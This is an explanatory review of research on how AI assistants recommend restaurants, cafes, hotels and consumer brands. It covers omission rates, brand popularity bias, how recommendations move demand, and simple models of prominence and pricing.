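Jack and colleagues found more direct evidence because they recorded the search results as well as the answers. In one test set-up, specialist brands appeared in only 8% of the relevant searches, compared with 77% for category leaders. But when a specialist did appear, the models recommended it 25 to 36% of the time, much the same as the 25 to 41% for leaders. Most specialists therefore dropped out before the model compared them with other brands. Regional brands did worse at both stages, and the models recommended only 13 to 26% of those that appeared.

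These associations do not show that a cafe owner who builds a website will get more recommendations. Professionally run venues tend to have websites, but they also tend to have marketing budgets, busy locations and contacts in the local press, none of which the census records. Pitenin acknowledges this, but still advises owners to "be documented before being excellent". An experiment could test this by building websites for randomly chosen cafes and comparing them with the rest, much as the Yelp experiment gave free advertising to randomly chosen restaurants.

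The way Pitenin chose the 620 comparison venues could also distort the two most interesting estimates, those for rating and review count. Pitenin selected the venues within groups defined by area, rating and number of reviews, and may not have taken the same fraction of every group.

Norly, a company that sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to restaurants and hotels, funded and carried out the study. Norly helps businesses build up their documentation, so the finding that documentation matters more than ratings suits it. Pitenin published the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection, and froze the data before running the models. Some results were also inconvenient for the company. The study partly aimed to test the popular belief that a listing in Foursquare's database helps a business appear in AI answers, and found no sign that it does. The precautions make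 selective reporting less likely, but no independent team has repeated the census elsewhere.

Documentation on the current web matters less when an assistant answers without searching, as ChatGPT did for about half of the product questions in Chen and Koudas' test. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) switched off web search and asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories. They repeated each request 40 times per model. All 240 cordless drill lists contained the same five brands: DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. Well-known brands such as Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared. L.L.Bean was missing from the hiking jacket lists, and Braun and Philips were missing from the coffee maker lists.

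Five measures of public attention, including advertising and press coverage, were all associated with a more prominent place in the lists. How often people searched Google for the brand was the strongest predictor, followed by how much they discussed it online. After accounting for these two, advertising spending added almost no predictive power. The study cannot establish whether the searches and conversations affect what the models learn, or whether well-liked brands simply get more searches, more discussion and more prominence in the lists.

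More detailed requests brought back some of the missing brands. When shoppers described their circumstances, such as doing home projects at weekends without being a professional, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists and L.L.Bean in only 5%. Both appeared in more than 80% when the requests used phrases from the brands' own marketing, which no ordinary shopper would type. The models had therefore learned about both brands in training, but rarely named them in response to ordinary requests. The study looked mainly at major brands, but a customer with an unusual need might also lead an assistant to name a small manufacturer, though only if the training data contained enough about it.

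### Choosing among businesses already found

In the Bali answers, star ratings were associated with the order in which venues were named but not with whether they were named at all. Mentions on the web showed the reverse, and this was the clearest difference between the two stages. A rating one standard deviation higher went with 17% higher odds of being named first. Pitenin describes rating as the strongest signal for order, but the study's own estimates are higher for the number of reviews and for coverage by review sites and blogs. Venues with websites or listed prices also had an advantage in order, though a smaller one than in being named at all.

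Ratings appear to matter far more in an experiment on hotels. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models to pick one from a list of five invented hotels. They randomly varied the guest rating, price, number of reviews and other details. Each model made about 3,000 choices in the main test, on behalf of a business traveller, a family on a budget or an environmentally minded couple.

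Raising a hotel's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 stars increased its chance of being picked by 31.6 percentage points, and raising its price from $129 to $249 a night reduced that chance by 30.0 points. The models chose from five hotels, so the average chance was 20%. The results imply that the models picked hotels with 4.7 stars about 38% of the time and those with 3.9 stars about 6% of the time.

Other details mattered less. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points, and having 2,100 reviews instead of 45 added 8.3. A note that the management responds to reviews made no measurable difference, although hotels are often told to respond. Being first on the list gave a hotel a small advantage, about the same as a $12 discount. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, the advantage was around 26 points, almost as large as the effect of a top rating.

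The hotel and Bali results are compatible because they concern different stages. Baig and colleagues gave the models all five hotels with their ratings, so their experiment shows how a model compares options it has already been given. In Bali, the assistants first had to find the venues, and they missed most of them. A cafe with 4.9 stars, 30 reviews and no website might easily win a comparison with four others, but an assistant will seldom find it in the first place.

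This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it directly. The studies also differ in other ways that could account for part of the gap. The hotel ratings were spread evenly over a wide range, and every listing stated its rating, whereas a travel blog about Ubud may not mention ratings. Picking one hotel to book is also a different task from listing four or five cafes. A direct test would follow the same businesses through both stages. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) used a similar approach for restaurants, asking models to name ten with and without a list of 100 real restaurants.

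The average ratings in SOCi's report give little support to its claim that ratings filter which locations assistants recommend at all. SOCi bases the claim on the locations that ChatGPT recommended, which averaged 4.3 stars. But the average location has 4.2 stars on Google, and the locations that Gemini recommended averaged 3.9. These averages are also not adjusted for any other factors.

Assistants' explanations for their choices are only a rough guide to what drove those choices. In the hotel experiment, the features that a model mentioned most often were broadly those that influenced it most. However, one model mentioned whether a hotel was branded or independent in 55% of its reasons, even though this hardly affected choices across the models. The models almost never mentioned the order of the list. A cafe owner who asks ChatGPT why it recommended a competitor should treat the reply with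 caution.

Two of the three authors work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also paid for the computing. The company's involvement is less of a concern than it would be in an observational study, because the hotel details were random. The bigger limitation is that the models received short, tidy descriptions of invented hotels, with no photographs or review text.

### How far assistants agree

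Pitenin compared the 20 venues that each of four assistants recommended most often. Any two assistants shared between 10 and 14 of their 20, and eight venues were on all four lists. The overlap was smallest between ChatGPT and Perplexity (Jaccard index 0.33) and largest between ChatGPT and Claude (0.54). This overlap matters because a cafe that ChatGPT ignores could still find customers through Gemini if the two named different businesses.

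Single answers vary much more, even when the same assistant gets the same question twice. Each of these top-20 lists combines hundreds of answers, which evens out much of the random variation, so the remaining differences largely reflect lasting differences between the assistants. These are still smaller than the differences between older platforms: in Li and Hecht's comparison, the ten best restaurants on Yelp and on Google typically had one name in common. The markets and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the assistants in Bali seem to draw on a common pool of well-documented places, and 85.6% of venues were missing from all four.

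Assistants agree most on famous brands. In tests by Jack and colleagues, the category leaders recommended by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had an average overlap of 0.64, compared with 0.40 for mid-sized brands. The numbers for smaller brands are too uncertain to show whether agreement falls further.

Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity 250 questions about 50 brands in fields from consulting to e-commerce. All three named the same brand most often for 57.2% of the questions in February 2026 and 60.8% in September. GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which both answered without searching, agreed with each other more than either did with Perplexity, which searched the web every time. Whether and what an assistant searches seems to be one source of disagreement.

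A small company's visibility depends much more than a category leader's on which search system an assistant uses, even when the model stays the same. Jack and colleagues replaced the models' usual web search with two other search services, Exa and Brave. Of the specialist brands that surfaced at all, 60% did so only through Exa or Brave, compared with 14% of category leaders.

Models also weigh the same facts differently. In the hotel experiment, an environmental certificate raised a hotel's chance by 0.2 to 29.9 percentage points, depending on the model. In SOCi's index of chains, Gemini recommended 38.4% of the locations of Batteries Plus Bulbs, an American battery and lighting retailer, while ChatGPT recommended 3.4%. The retailer appears in Google's local pack 92.3% of the time, and Gemini uses Google's map data, which probably explains much of the difference.

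### Recommendations of closed venues

Assistants sometimes name businesses that have closed. In the Bali answers, Pitenin found 93 mentions of 14 permanently closed venues. Only one name, with 10 mentions, was probably made up. Together, these errors account for less than 1% of the 12,439 mentions. The true number of closed venues may be higher, because Pitenin looked for closures among names that did not match the census and could not verify many of them.

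A closed cafe still has its reviews, blog posts and place in old lists of the best brunches, and these kinds of material are associated with being recommended. An assistant that recommends the cafe may be accurately repeating out-of-date sources. Closed venues make up under 1% of mentions, so they take little visibility away from open ones. The harm falls mostly on customers who make the trip.

Outdated or incorrect details may harm open businesses more. SOCi found that business information in ChatGPT and Perplexity, such as addresses and opening hours, was about 68% accurate. Gemini scored 100%, but SOCi checked accuracy against Google Maps, which is where Gemini gets its information. If Google Maps had a wrong address, SOCi would have marked Gemini correct for repeating it and ChatGPT wrong for giving the right one.

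A new business, such as a cafe that opened last month, may be missing from assistants' answers for a while even if it is excellent, because it has had little time to collect reviews or appear in guides. The Bali census did not record when venues opened, so it cannot show how long new ones take to appear.

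## Do independents gain on chains, and do some neighbourhoods lose out?

Independents could gain as a group even if assistants ignored most of them, as long as the few they named drew enough customers away from chains. Counting the businesses that assistants name therefore does not show who gains. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, by Lin Chen, Guangyuan Weng and Esteban Moro of Northeastern University, combines an audit of restaurant recommendations with data on where people eat. It estimates that if one dining decision in ten followed an AI model's recommendation, the average independent restaurant would take in about $14,300 more a year and the average McDonald's about $42,400 less.

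The audit covers 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. The researchers invented 320 users by combining eight age groups, five income bands, two sexes and four relationships to the neighbourhood, from local resident to tourist. For every user in every neighbourhood, they asked five models for ten restaurants within five kilometres, once with a list of real venues to choose from and once without. That came to nearly a million queries. Three of the models were older (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two were recent (GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

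### With and without a list

Without a list, the models never named 94.2% of the places to eat within five kilometres. Some of these omissions were unavoidable, because 320 answers of ten names can cover at most 3,200 places, and the densest parts of New York may well have more. The models also gave many names that the researchers could not match to any real venue nearby. In an earlier version of the study, with three models, such names made up 36.8% of all the different names given.

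In the other setting, each model received the names and addresses of 100 real venues and had to pick ten. The models invented almost nothing, but on average 41.5% of the venues appeared in none of the 320 answers. If a model had picked at random each time, the chance of a given venue never appearing would have been 0.9^320, which is practically zero.

As in Bali, the share of restaurants that are invisible depends on the questions. Here all 320 users made the same plain request for restaurants, so the two-fifths figure may not hold for other requests. The lists also included coffee shops, which could reasonably be left out when someone asks for a restaurant.

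All five models overlooked the same 18.8% of venues, compared with 2.0% if each had chosen independently. Those businesses would therefore gain little if customers switched to another assistant. The order of the lists given to the models may explain part of the overlap. Pitenin, whose Bali audit gave the models no list of candidates, warns that list order can affect a model's choices. If the 100 venues stayed in the same order throughout, models that favour early entries would have skipped the same later ones.

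Chen, Weng and Moro then estimated which venue features were associated with being recommended at least once. The odds ratios are for a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature.

| Feature of the venue | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of Yelp reviews | 1.39 |
| Typical spend per transaction | 1.13 |
| Number of visits | 1.12 |
| Yelp rating | 1.02 |
| Visitors from a narrow range of incomes | 0.97 |

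On the logarithmic scale that such models use, review count had about fourteen times the effect of rating. But the lists contained no ratings or review counts, so either could affect the results only through what a model had learned in training. A restaurant with thousands of reviews probably has far more text about it on the web than one with thirty, whatever its rating. Ratings mattered far more in the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, where every listing included them, so an assistant that retrieves current ratings could behave quite differently from the models in this audit.

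The five features together explain little of the variation (a pseudo R² of 0.048, where 1 would be a perfect prediction). Much of the rest may come from the venue's name, which often indicates the type of food and whether the venue belongs to a chain.

### Newer models and web search

The newer models seem to recommend a wider range of venues. The earlier version tested three models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash rather than 2.5, and their average invisibility rate was 96.8% without a list and 47.5% with one. Adding the two recent models lowered these averages to 94.2% and 41.5%. If the switch between older Gemini models made little difference, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash must have left out, on average, roughly 90% of venues without a list and a third with one.

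Web search could lead a model to invent fewer names, because it can read current pages, but also to name fewer different places if its searches keep returning the same few guides. Chen, Weng and Moro ran GPT-6 Luna with and without search to test for both effects. Search does not eliminate omissions, since the assistants in the Bali study could all search the web and still left out most venues.

### Which neighbourhoods lose out

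Without a list, the models invented more restaurants in neighbourhoods that appeared less in the data. The share of invented names was about ten percentage points lower in neighbourhoods with one standard deviation more restaurant visits, and about three points lower in those with more Yelp reviews. It was also lower where more residents had degrees. After the researchers accounted for these features, richer neighbourhoods had more invented names. They suggest that affluent areas have more niche restaurants that locals know well but few people write about online.

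The invisibility rate, the share of real restaurants that the models didn't name, varied much less between neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods with one standard deviation more visits had a rate 0.9 percentage points lower on average. That difference is small next to the overall rate of 94.2%, but it is about a sixth of the 5.8% of venues that the models did name. When every neighbourhood had a list of 100 venues, the rate was slightly higher in dense, walkable and well-educated areas. Median income had no clear link with invisibility in either setting, so the audit gives little support to the idea that models omit restaurants in poor areas more often.

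The study could easily have missed such a pattern, however. A circle with a five-kilometre radius covers 79 square kilometres, while all of San Francisco, which has 42 neighbourhoods in the study, covers about 120. So the venues counted for a poor neighbourhood are often mostly the same as those for a rich one nearby. A model could recommend dozens of restaurants on one side of a main road and none on the other, and both neighbourhoods would have nearly the same invisibility rate.

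### Different users, different restaurants

The models chose from the same 100 venues but recommended different restaurants to rich and poor users. In the earlier version of the study, the venues they offered to users with household incomes above $200,000 cost about twice as much per transaction as those offered to users with incomes below $25,000, and had 38% fewer visits. Richer users were also offered venues that were farther from the centre of the neighbourhood and drew customers from a narrower range of incomes. The difference in customers' income range remained after the researchers accounted for price.

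The assistant recommended more expensive and less visited places to tourists than to residents, and cheaper and busier ones to users under 20. A small restaurant's visibility therefore depends on who its potential customers are and how much the assistant can infer about them. An inexpensive family restaurant could appear often for one group and almost never for another. But the prompts stated each user's income, which few real users do, so the differences may be smaller in everyday use.

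*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) found that in housing searches for most of the cities it covered, models kept steering users described as Black towards majority-Black neighbourhoods even after the users stated other preferences. Many shops and cafes depend on nearby residents for customers, so advice about where to live could also affect their income, although the study did not look at businesses.

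### From recommendations to revenue

To estimate effects on revenue, Chen, Weng and Moro started from the number of visits to each venue, which they took from phone-location data and scaled up to match the census population. They then assumed that a fraction *a* of dining decisions would follow the models' recommendations instead:

change in visits = *a* × (share of recommendations − share of actual visits) × total visits

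Suppose a neighbourhood has 100,000 restaurant visits a year, and one chain outlet receives 8% of the visits but only 2% of the recommendations. With *a* at 10%, the change is 0.10 × (0.02 − 0.08) × 100,000, so the outlet loses 600 of its 8,000 visits. If the typical spend is $10 a visit, it loses $6,000 in revenue.

Averaged over the five models and five cities, this calculation gives the gain of about $14,300 for independents and the loss of about $42,400 for McDonald's outlets. The earlier version, which lacked the newer models, gave similar results ($12,101 and $41,405) and also estimated a loss of $36,921 for each outlet of the chicken chain Chick-fil-A. By type of food, seafood restaurants and bars gained most, at around $20,000 each, while fast-food outlets lost about $13,000 and cafes about $3,300. These estimates are consistent with Luca's finding that chains lost market share as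 Yelp spread.

The 10% is an assumption and applies to all dining decisions, including the many that involve no search. The researchers also tried 5% and 20%, but the formula is proportional to *a*, so this only halves or doubles every result and cannot change who gains. The formula also keeps the number of visits in each neighbourhood constant, so it cannot show whether one neighbourhood would lose diners to another, which an assistant could easily cause by sending people across town.

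The dollar amounts are less reliable than the direction. Modern Restaurant Management's *A Million a Minute* puts average yearly sales at $4 million for a McDonald's outlet and $7.2 million for a Chick-fil-A. The trade publication Restaurant Dive also reports the Chick-fil-A figure, citing rankings by the research firm Circana. A loss of $42,400 is only about 1% of an average McDonald's outlet's sales, but an outlet that the models never recommended would lose 10% of its visits. Either McDonald's receives nearly its full share of recommendations, which seems unlikely, or the data miss much of its revenue. For example, phone locations would not capture delivery orders and may miss quick drive-through stops.

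### How much of the shift is arithmetic?

Each answer lists ten different venues, so even a restaurant that appears in all 320 answers receives only 10% of the 3,200 recommendations. For its share of recommendations to match its 8% share of visits, the chain outlet in the example would have to appear in 80% of the answers. Visits have no such limit, because the same person can go to the same McDonald's three times a week.

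A model that recommended venues at random would also shift visits away from busy outlets. With 100 venues, each would receive about 1% of the recommendations, and the outlet with 8% of the visits would lose 700 visits, more than the 600 it lost when it had 2% of the recommendations.

*Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel, 2024) found the same effect with films. It compared the popularity of recommended films with that of films each user had already watched, on a scale where zero means equally popular. Always recommending the most popular films scored 1.46, while recommending random films scored −4.02, because people mostly watch films far more popular than average.

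The restaurant simulation compares recommendations with actual visits, not with random choices, so the $14,300 combines this levelling effect with any real tendency of the models to favour independents. Repeating the calculation with random recommendations from the same lists would separate the two.

Other choices in the simulation also favour independents. The visit data include coffee shops, but the prompts ask for restaurants, which partly explains why Starbucks loses visits. The simulation also assumes that diners who switch from fast food to a seafood restaurant will pay seafood prices. If the 600 visits in the example moved to a restaurant that charges $25 a visit, it would gain $15,000 while the chain outlet lost $6,000. In reality, many of those diners would not spend more than twice as much on lunch just because an assistant suggested it.

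The levelling effect also explains how models can favour busy, much-reviewed venues and still move visits from chains to independents. In the example list of 100 venues, the outlet gets twice the average share of recommendations but loses visits because its share of visits is eight times the average.

Many restaurants lose out despite the average gain of $14,300. In the simulation, any restaurant that a model never recommends loses 10% of its visits, whether or not it belongs to a chain. A typical model never recommends 41.5% of venues, probably including many independents. An old deli with 5,000 reviews is more likely to gain than a family restaurant with 40.

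### Would fast-food customers ask?

Someone who picks up breakfast at a drive-through on the way to work is unlikely to ask an assistant where to eat. *Effect of mobile food environments on fast food visits* used location data from 11 US metropolitan areas to study how the outlets people come across in their daily routines affect their fast-food visits. To test for a causal effect, it used events that disrupt those routines, such as moving house. If habit and convenience account for most fast-food visits, recommendations will redirect few of them.

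The simulation redirects the same fraction of every kind of visit, so it assumes that people who follow a model's advice would otherwise have eaten at the same places as everyone else. In the example, 8% of them would have gone to the chain outlet. If the figure were only 3%, because most of the outlet's regulars never consult an assistant, its loss would shrink from 600 visits to 100. At 1%, it would gain 100 visits. The chains' losses therefore depend on where people who consult assistants would otherwise have eaten, which the study did not measure. The estimates are more plausible for a dinner out or a meal in an unfamiliar city than for an ordinary weekday lunch.

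### Do models favour big brands?

Several studies of consumer products have found that language models favour large brands, which seems to contradict the restaurant results. In an early one, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) had four models fill in blanks in sentences about shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. The models tended to link global brands with flattering words and local brands with unflattering ones.

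However, when a user stated a home country and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price, three of the four models chose the local brand 75 to 85% of the time. GPT-4o almost always did so for shoes, clothing and drinks, but chose the global brand for electronics 98% of the time. The prompt named no brands, so it tested how the models responded to the word "local", not whether they could name a local business. Still, a request for a nearby restaurant implies a location, which may be one reason chains do worse in restaurant requests than in product requests.

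The best recent evidence of a bias towards big brands is *The Popular Get More Popular* by Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026). They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity 80 questions about sports goods, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel in Italy, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people searched for its name on Google. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared in the text or among the cited sources 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

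Web search did not reduce this advantage. For every tenfold increase in popularity, a brand appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without search and 0.89 more with it. Adding a short description of the buyer's circumstances reduced the advantage from 0.98 to between 0.80 and 0.89, although the smallest reduction was not statistically significant. Customers who explain what they need may therefore hear about slightly more small brands than those who just ask for the best.

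A brand with ten times the searches appears in less than one more answer in a hundred, which is a modest increase. The most popular brands appear more often than average, but probably by much less than their lead in searches or sales. The same was true of the chain outlet that had 2% of recommendations but 8% of visits. Monaco and colleagues compared each brand with the average brand, while Chen, Weng and Moro compared each restaurant with its actual trade, so a large company can do well by the first standard and badly by the second. The Italian study also left out brands that no engine mentioned at least five times, so it may understate how much the smallest firms lose.

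How much language models seem to favour popular items also depends on what they are compared with. Older recommendation systems learn from what other customers bought or watched, which favours popular items. On the film scale, two common versions of these systems scored 0.63 and 0.96, while GPT-4 scored 0.39 and Claude 2.1 scored 0.38. GPT-3.5 scored 0.68, slightly worse than the better older system. All the language models still recommended films more popular than those the users had been watching. They were also much less accurate than the older systems because they had no data on other users' viewing.

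Lichtenberg and both colleagues worked for Amazon, and the models they tested are now old. However, a survey of the field, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), also concludes that language models often have a weaker popularity bias than traditional systems. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that language models still had this bias.

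How much a famous name helps also depends on what other information the model has. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested three models on sets of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. In head-to-head comparisons, however, an invented brand won half the time when its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. Claude favoured the known name more than the other two models did.

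Across all of Chu and Hou's trials, the brand name explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings, compared with 82.4% for details such as price and rating. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied the details, but the name seems to act mainly as a tiebreaker. The restaurant lists contained only names and addresses, so famous names could easily have dominated, yet chains' share of the models' recommendations was still smaller than their share of visits. The models may treat a request for a recommendation as a request for something more distinctive than a burger chain the user already knows.

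A business that is missing from the training data is worse off than a little-known one that is in it. Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. That page ranked 0.44 places lower under an invented brand and product name than under its real ones. When the product name stayed invented, a little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented brand. A well-known brand did not do significantly better than the little-known one. A newly opened independent restaurant is much like the invented brand, whereas a chain's new branch has a name that already appears throughout the training data.

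## How much demand does a recommendation move?

The restaurant simulation assumed that one dining decision in ten would follow an assistant's advice. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) studied what people actually do after an assistant recommends a consumer brand. It used a panel of people in two English-speaking countries who had agreed to share both their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

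### After the answer

Someone who asks about running watches might have looked up Garmin that week anyway. Iannelli and Ai therefore compared the seven days after an answer with the same person's behaviour in three earlier weeks, which began 14, 21 and 28 days before it. They also excluded anyone who had searched for the brand, visited its site or viewed it at a retailer in the week before the answer. Otherwise the results would include mentions such as "your Netflix download" in answers to subscribers who would have returned to Netflix anyway.

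The table converts their percentages into counts per 1,000 recommendations. The last column shows the increase when the assistant mentioned a brand only in passing.

| Action within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Increase | Increase after a passing mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 29 | 72 | 43 | 18 |
| Visited the brand's website | 31 | 55 | 24 | 11 |
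| Viewed the brand on a retailer's site | 8 | 18 | 10 | 3 |

One person can appear in all three rows, so the increases do not add up to 77 people. More than 950 of the 1,000 recommendations produced no additional search.

People shopping for a watch may look at more watch brands whichever ones the assistant names. To check this, Iannelli and Ai looked at brands of the same type that the same answer had left out. Per 1,000 recommendations, searches rose by 44 for the recommended brand and by 6 for the unnamed ones, while website visits rose by 27 and 3. Retailer-page views rose by 8 and 3, which are too close to distinguish with confidence. Subtracting the increase for unnamed brands leaves about 38 searches, 24 website visits and 5 retailer-page views.

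Another of their checks is weaker than it looks. When they excluded anyone who had contact with the brand in the past 28 days, the increase in website visits grew from 24 to 45. But this exclusion also removes all activity from the earlier weeks used for comparison, so the increase would grow even if people behaved no differently after the answer.

The order in which the assistant named brands made little difference. Across all mentions, searches rose by 21 per 1,000 for brands named first, 20 for those named second and 25 for those named later. On Expedia's hotel list, by contrast, hotels in higher positions drew many more clicks. A written answer with four names is short enough to read to the end, which may be why being named at all seems to matter more than the order.

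The main doubt is whether people had already half decided before they asked. Someone who asks for a light watch with a long battery life may have a model in mind, and the assistant may simply name it. The increases were only slightly smaller when the assistant brought up the brand unprompted (34 searches, 22 website visits and 7 retailer-page views). However, only an experiment that randomly varied the recommendations could settle the question. The panel data also show no purchases.

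The brands were all well known, so the results may not apply to a corner cafe. Someone who has never heard of the cafe has more reason to look it up but less reason to trust it. Among the brands studied, fame made no clear difference to the increase. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells analysis of how brands appear in AI answers, and they do not say how many people were in the panel.

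### Visits without a link

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, also followed people to individual product pages at twenty large online retailers, mainly from July to October 2026. They again excluded anyone who had visited the store in the previous week. Visits to a product's page within a day rose from 0.2 to about 21 per 1,000 answers that named that specific product.

The researchers also tested whether people were just viewing popular products. On days when someone opened a product page at the store in question, 44% saw a product from their own answer. When they substituted another person's answer about the same store and the same kind of product, the match rate fell to 1.5%. The results were nearly the same in an earlier five-month period, at 42% and 1.2%.

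Some answers suggested a store without naming a product, which is more like recommending a cafe. These added 36 store visits per 1,000 answers within a day, compared with 9 for a passing mention. But the stores were large retailers that most people already know.

Only 11% of visits after a recommendation came through the assistant's link, while 54% followed a web search. A shop owner who checks the website's statistics will therefore credit Google with many customers who first saw the shop's name in ChatGPT.

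This limits what researchers can learn from sales through links. Kaiser and Schulze (2026), in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, analysed Google Analytics data from 973 websites with $20 billion in combined revenue between August 2024 and July 2025. Links in ChatGPT led to less than 0.2% of visits and to 50,251 purchases worth about $7 million, or three in every 10,000. If links carried only a fifth of the additional visits ChatGPT generated, as they did in the later study of twenty retailers, ChatGPT would have accounted for less than 1% of traffic to these sites.

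That share has probably grown since, because two-thirds of the year's purchases by visitors from ChatGPT came in its last three months or so. After adjusting for website, device and month, Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from Google's unpaid results were 13% more likely to make a purchase than visitors from ChatGPT, and those from social media adverts were 53% less likely. On websites selling complicated things such as vehicles and financial services, ChatGPT visitors bought more often than visitors from unpaid search. Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, the market research company that supplied the data.

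### Checking a recommendation

Many of those web searches are probably checks on what the assistant wrote. In Yext's survey, 53% of AI users searched Google or Bing after a recommendation, 49% visited the business's website, 42% clicked the sources and 28% looked for reviews. People with the highest trust in AI checked on Google about as often as neutral users (62% and 63%), according to an earlier set of results in Yext's *Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026).

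Other surveys had similar results. According to the search consultant Hartzer, 97% of the 455 AI users in BrightLocal's survey at least sometimes compared a recommendation with real reviews, and 42% always did. In *Only 2% of Consumers Buy From an AI-Recommended Brand Without Checking It* (2026), Idea Grove found that 2% would buy from an unfamiliar brand on an assistant's recommendation alone. All these companies sell help with the places where people check recommendations, such as listings, reviews and press coverage, so high rates of checking are good for their business.

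Recommendations appear to move far more demand in surveys than in browsing data. Half of the AI users in Yext's survey say they visit the business's website, but the browsing panel made only 24 additional visits per 1,000 recommendations. Survey respondents are probably thinking of times when they were seriously looking for something, whereas the panel data include every recommendation, even those for the three or four other businesses named in the same answer.

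Small effects also add up over time. Dalchow, in *AI Search Is Not Replacing Google*, cites a Yext figure that 28% of consumers had, within six months, gone to a local business for the first time on an AI tool's advice. If someone has a 2.4% chance of following any one recommendation, they have a 29% chance of following at least one out of 14. At four or five names per answer, they would get 14 recommendations from only three or four questions.

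Reviews can still affect demand after an AI answer engine recommends a business, if customers check them before choosing. A cafe with a poor rating may appear in the answer but then lose a customer who looks it up on Google Maps.

### A town with ten cafes

A simple formula combines these steps:

customers gained = local searches × share put to assistants × chance of being named × chance of being followed

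Suppose people in a town search for a cafe 10,000 times a month and use an AI assistant for 20% of those searches. That share is close to the 23% of Americans who used an AI tool in their latest local search. Assume also that the assistant names one cafe per answer, and that this leads 5% of users to go there instead of elsewhere. A cafe named in every answer then gains 10,000 × 0.20 × 1 × 0.05 = 100 customers a month, and a cafe named in a tenth of the answers gains 10.

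The town has ten cafes. The table shows how these 100 customers divide between them if the assistant always names the same cafe or picks one at random each time. For comparison, it includes an invented split for a ranked list, in which the cafes receive 28, 19, 14, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3 customers.

| What people see | Busiest cafe | Fifth cafe | Last cafe | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
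| A ranked list of all ten | 28 | 8 | 3 | 0.40 |
| The same name every time | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One name drawn at random | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last row gives long-run averages. In a single month, some cafes would get 7 customers and others 13 by chance, for a Gini coefficient of about 0.16. Over a year, the coefficient would fall to about 0.05.

An assistant that gives each user one name can thus concentrate demand far more than a ranked list or spread it almost evenly, depending on how much its answers vary. If it named one business half the time and otherwise picked one of the other nine at random, the coefficient would be 0.40, the same as for the ranked list.

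Chen and Koudas repeated the same request and found that real assistants vary their answers. But this variation helps only the businesses that the assistant chooses from. If it chose at random among three of ten cafes and never named the other seven, the coefficient would be 0.70. The Bali results look more like this, since the assistants named hundreds of venues but left out most of the market.

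Measured inequality is lower among well-known brands. Żatuchin calculated how evenly assistants divided their recommendations among ten brands in each of five industries, and the highest Gini coefficient was 0.42, for e-commerce. Żatuchin chose the brands in advance, so the figure leaves out any companies outside that list.

Assistants also handle only part of the town's searches. Suppose the other 8,000 searches still go through the ranked list and bring in another 400 customers. If the assistant always names the cafe at the top of that list, that cafe's share of all 500 customers rises from 28% to 42%, and the Gini coefficient for the whole town rises from 0.40 to 0.50. If the assistant picks at random, the coefficient falls to 0.32. If it always names the cafe at the bottom, the top and bottom cafes get 112 customers each, and the coefficient barely changes (0.39). An assistant that handles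 a fifth of searches can therefore greatly change one cafe's trade while changing inequality across the town only moderately.

### Prices when everyone looks at the same seller first

The example holds prices constant, but sellers may change their prices when customers start to look at one of them first. *Prominence and Consumer Search* (Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou, 2009) models a market in which all customers begin with the same "prominent" firm. It takes effort for customers to find out each firm's price and whether its product suits them, so they stop searching when they find something good enough.

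*Ordered Consumer Search* (Armstrong, 2017) includes a three-option example that shows how a customer can miss the best choice. If the options are cafes, each has a score that reflects how promising it looks and how much effort it takes to check. The customer checks the cafe with the highest score first and keeps going only while an unchecked cafe's score is above the value of the best one found so far. Say the scores are 10, 5 and 3, and the cafes would turn out to be worth 4, 2 and 7 to this customer. After checking the first two, the customer goes back to the first and never checks the third, which is the best, because its score of 3 is below 4. If an assistant's mention raises a cafe's score, it can change which cafes people check, as well as the order.

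When no firm is better than the others, the prominent one charges less than its rivals. Zhou (2009) explains why in *Prominence and Consumer Search: The Case With Multiple Prominent Firms*. Some customers buy a product as soon as they see it, while others look elsewhere and come back. Those who come back have found nothing better, so a slightly higher price loses few of them. A prominent firm makes more of its sales to people who have just started looking and could easily move on, so it has a reason to keep its price down. The other firms mostly meet customers who have already been disappointed elsewhere, and can charge them more.

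In the 2009 model, making one of several equally good firms prominent typically raises the industry's total profit and leaves customers worse off, even though the prominent firm charges less. Customers pay more at the other firms, and the price gap discourages them from looking for a product that would suit them better. If the firms differ in quality and the best one is prominent, however, both customers and the industry gain.

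Whether customers gain from assistants' recommendations depends largely on whether assistants name the better businesses. In Bali, assistants were no more likely to name higher-rated venues than otherwise similar lower-rated ones, so customers would not necessarily gain.

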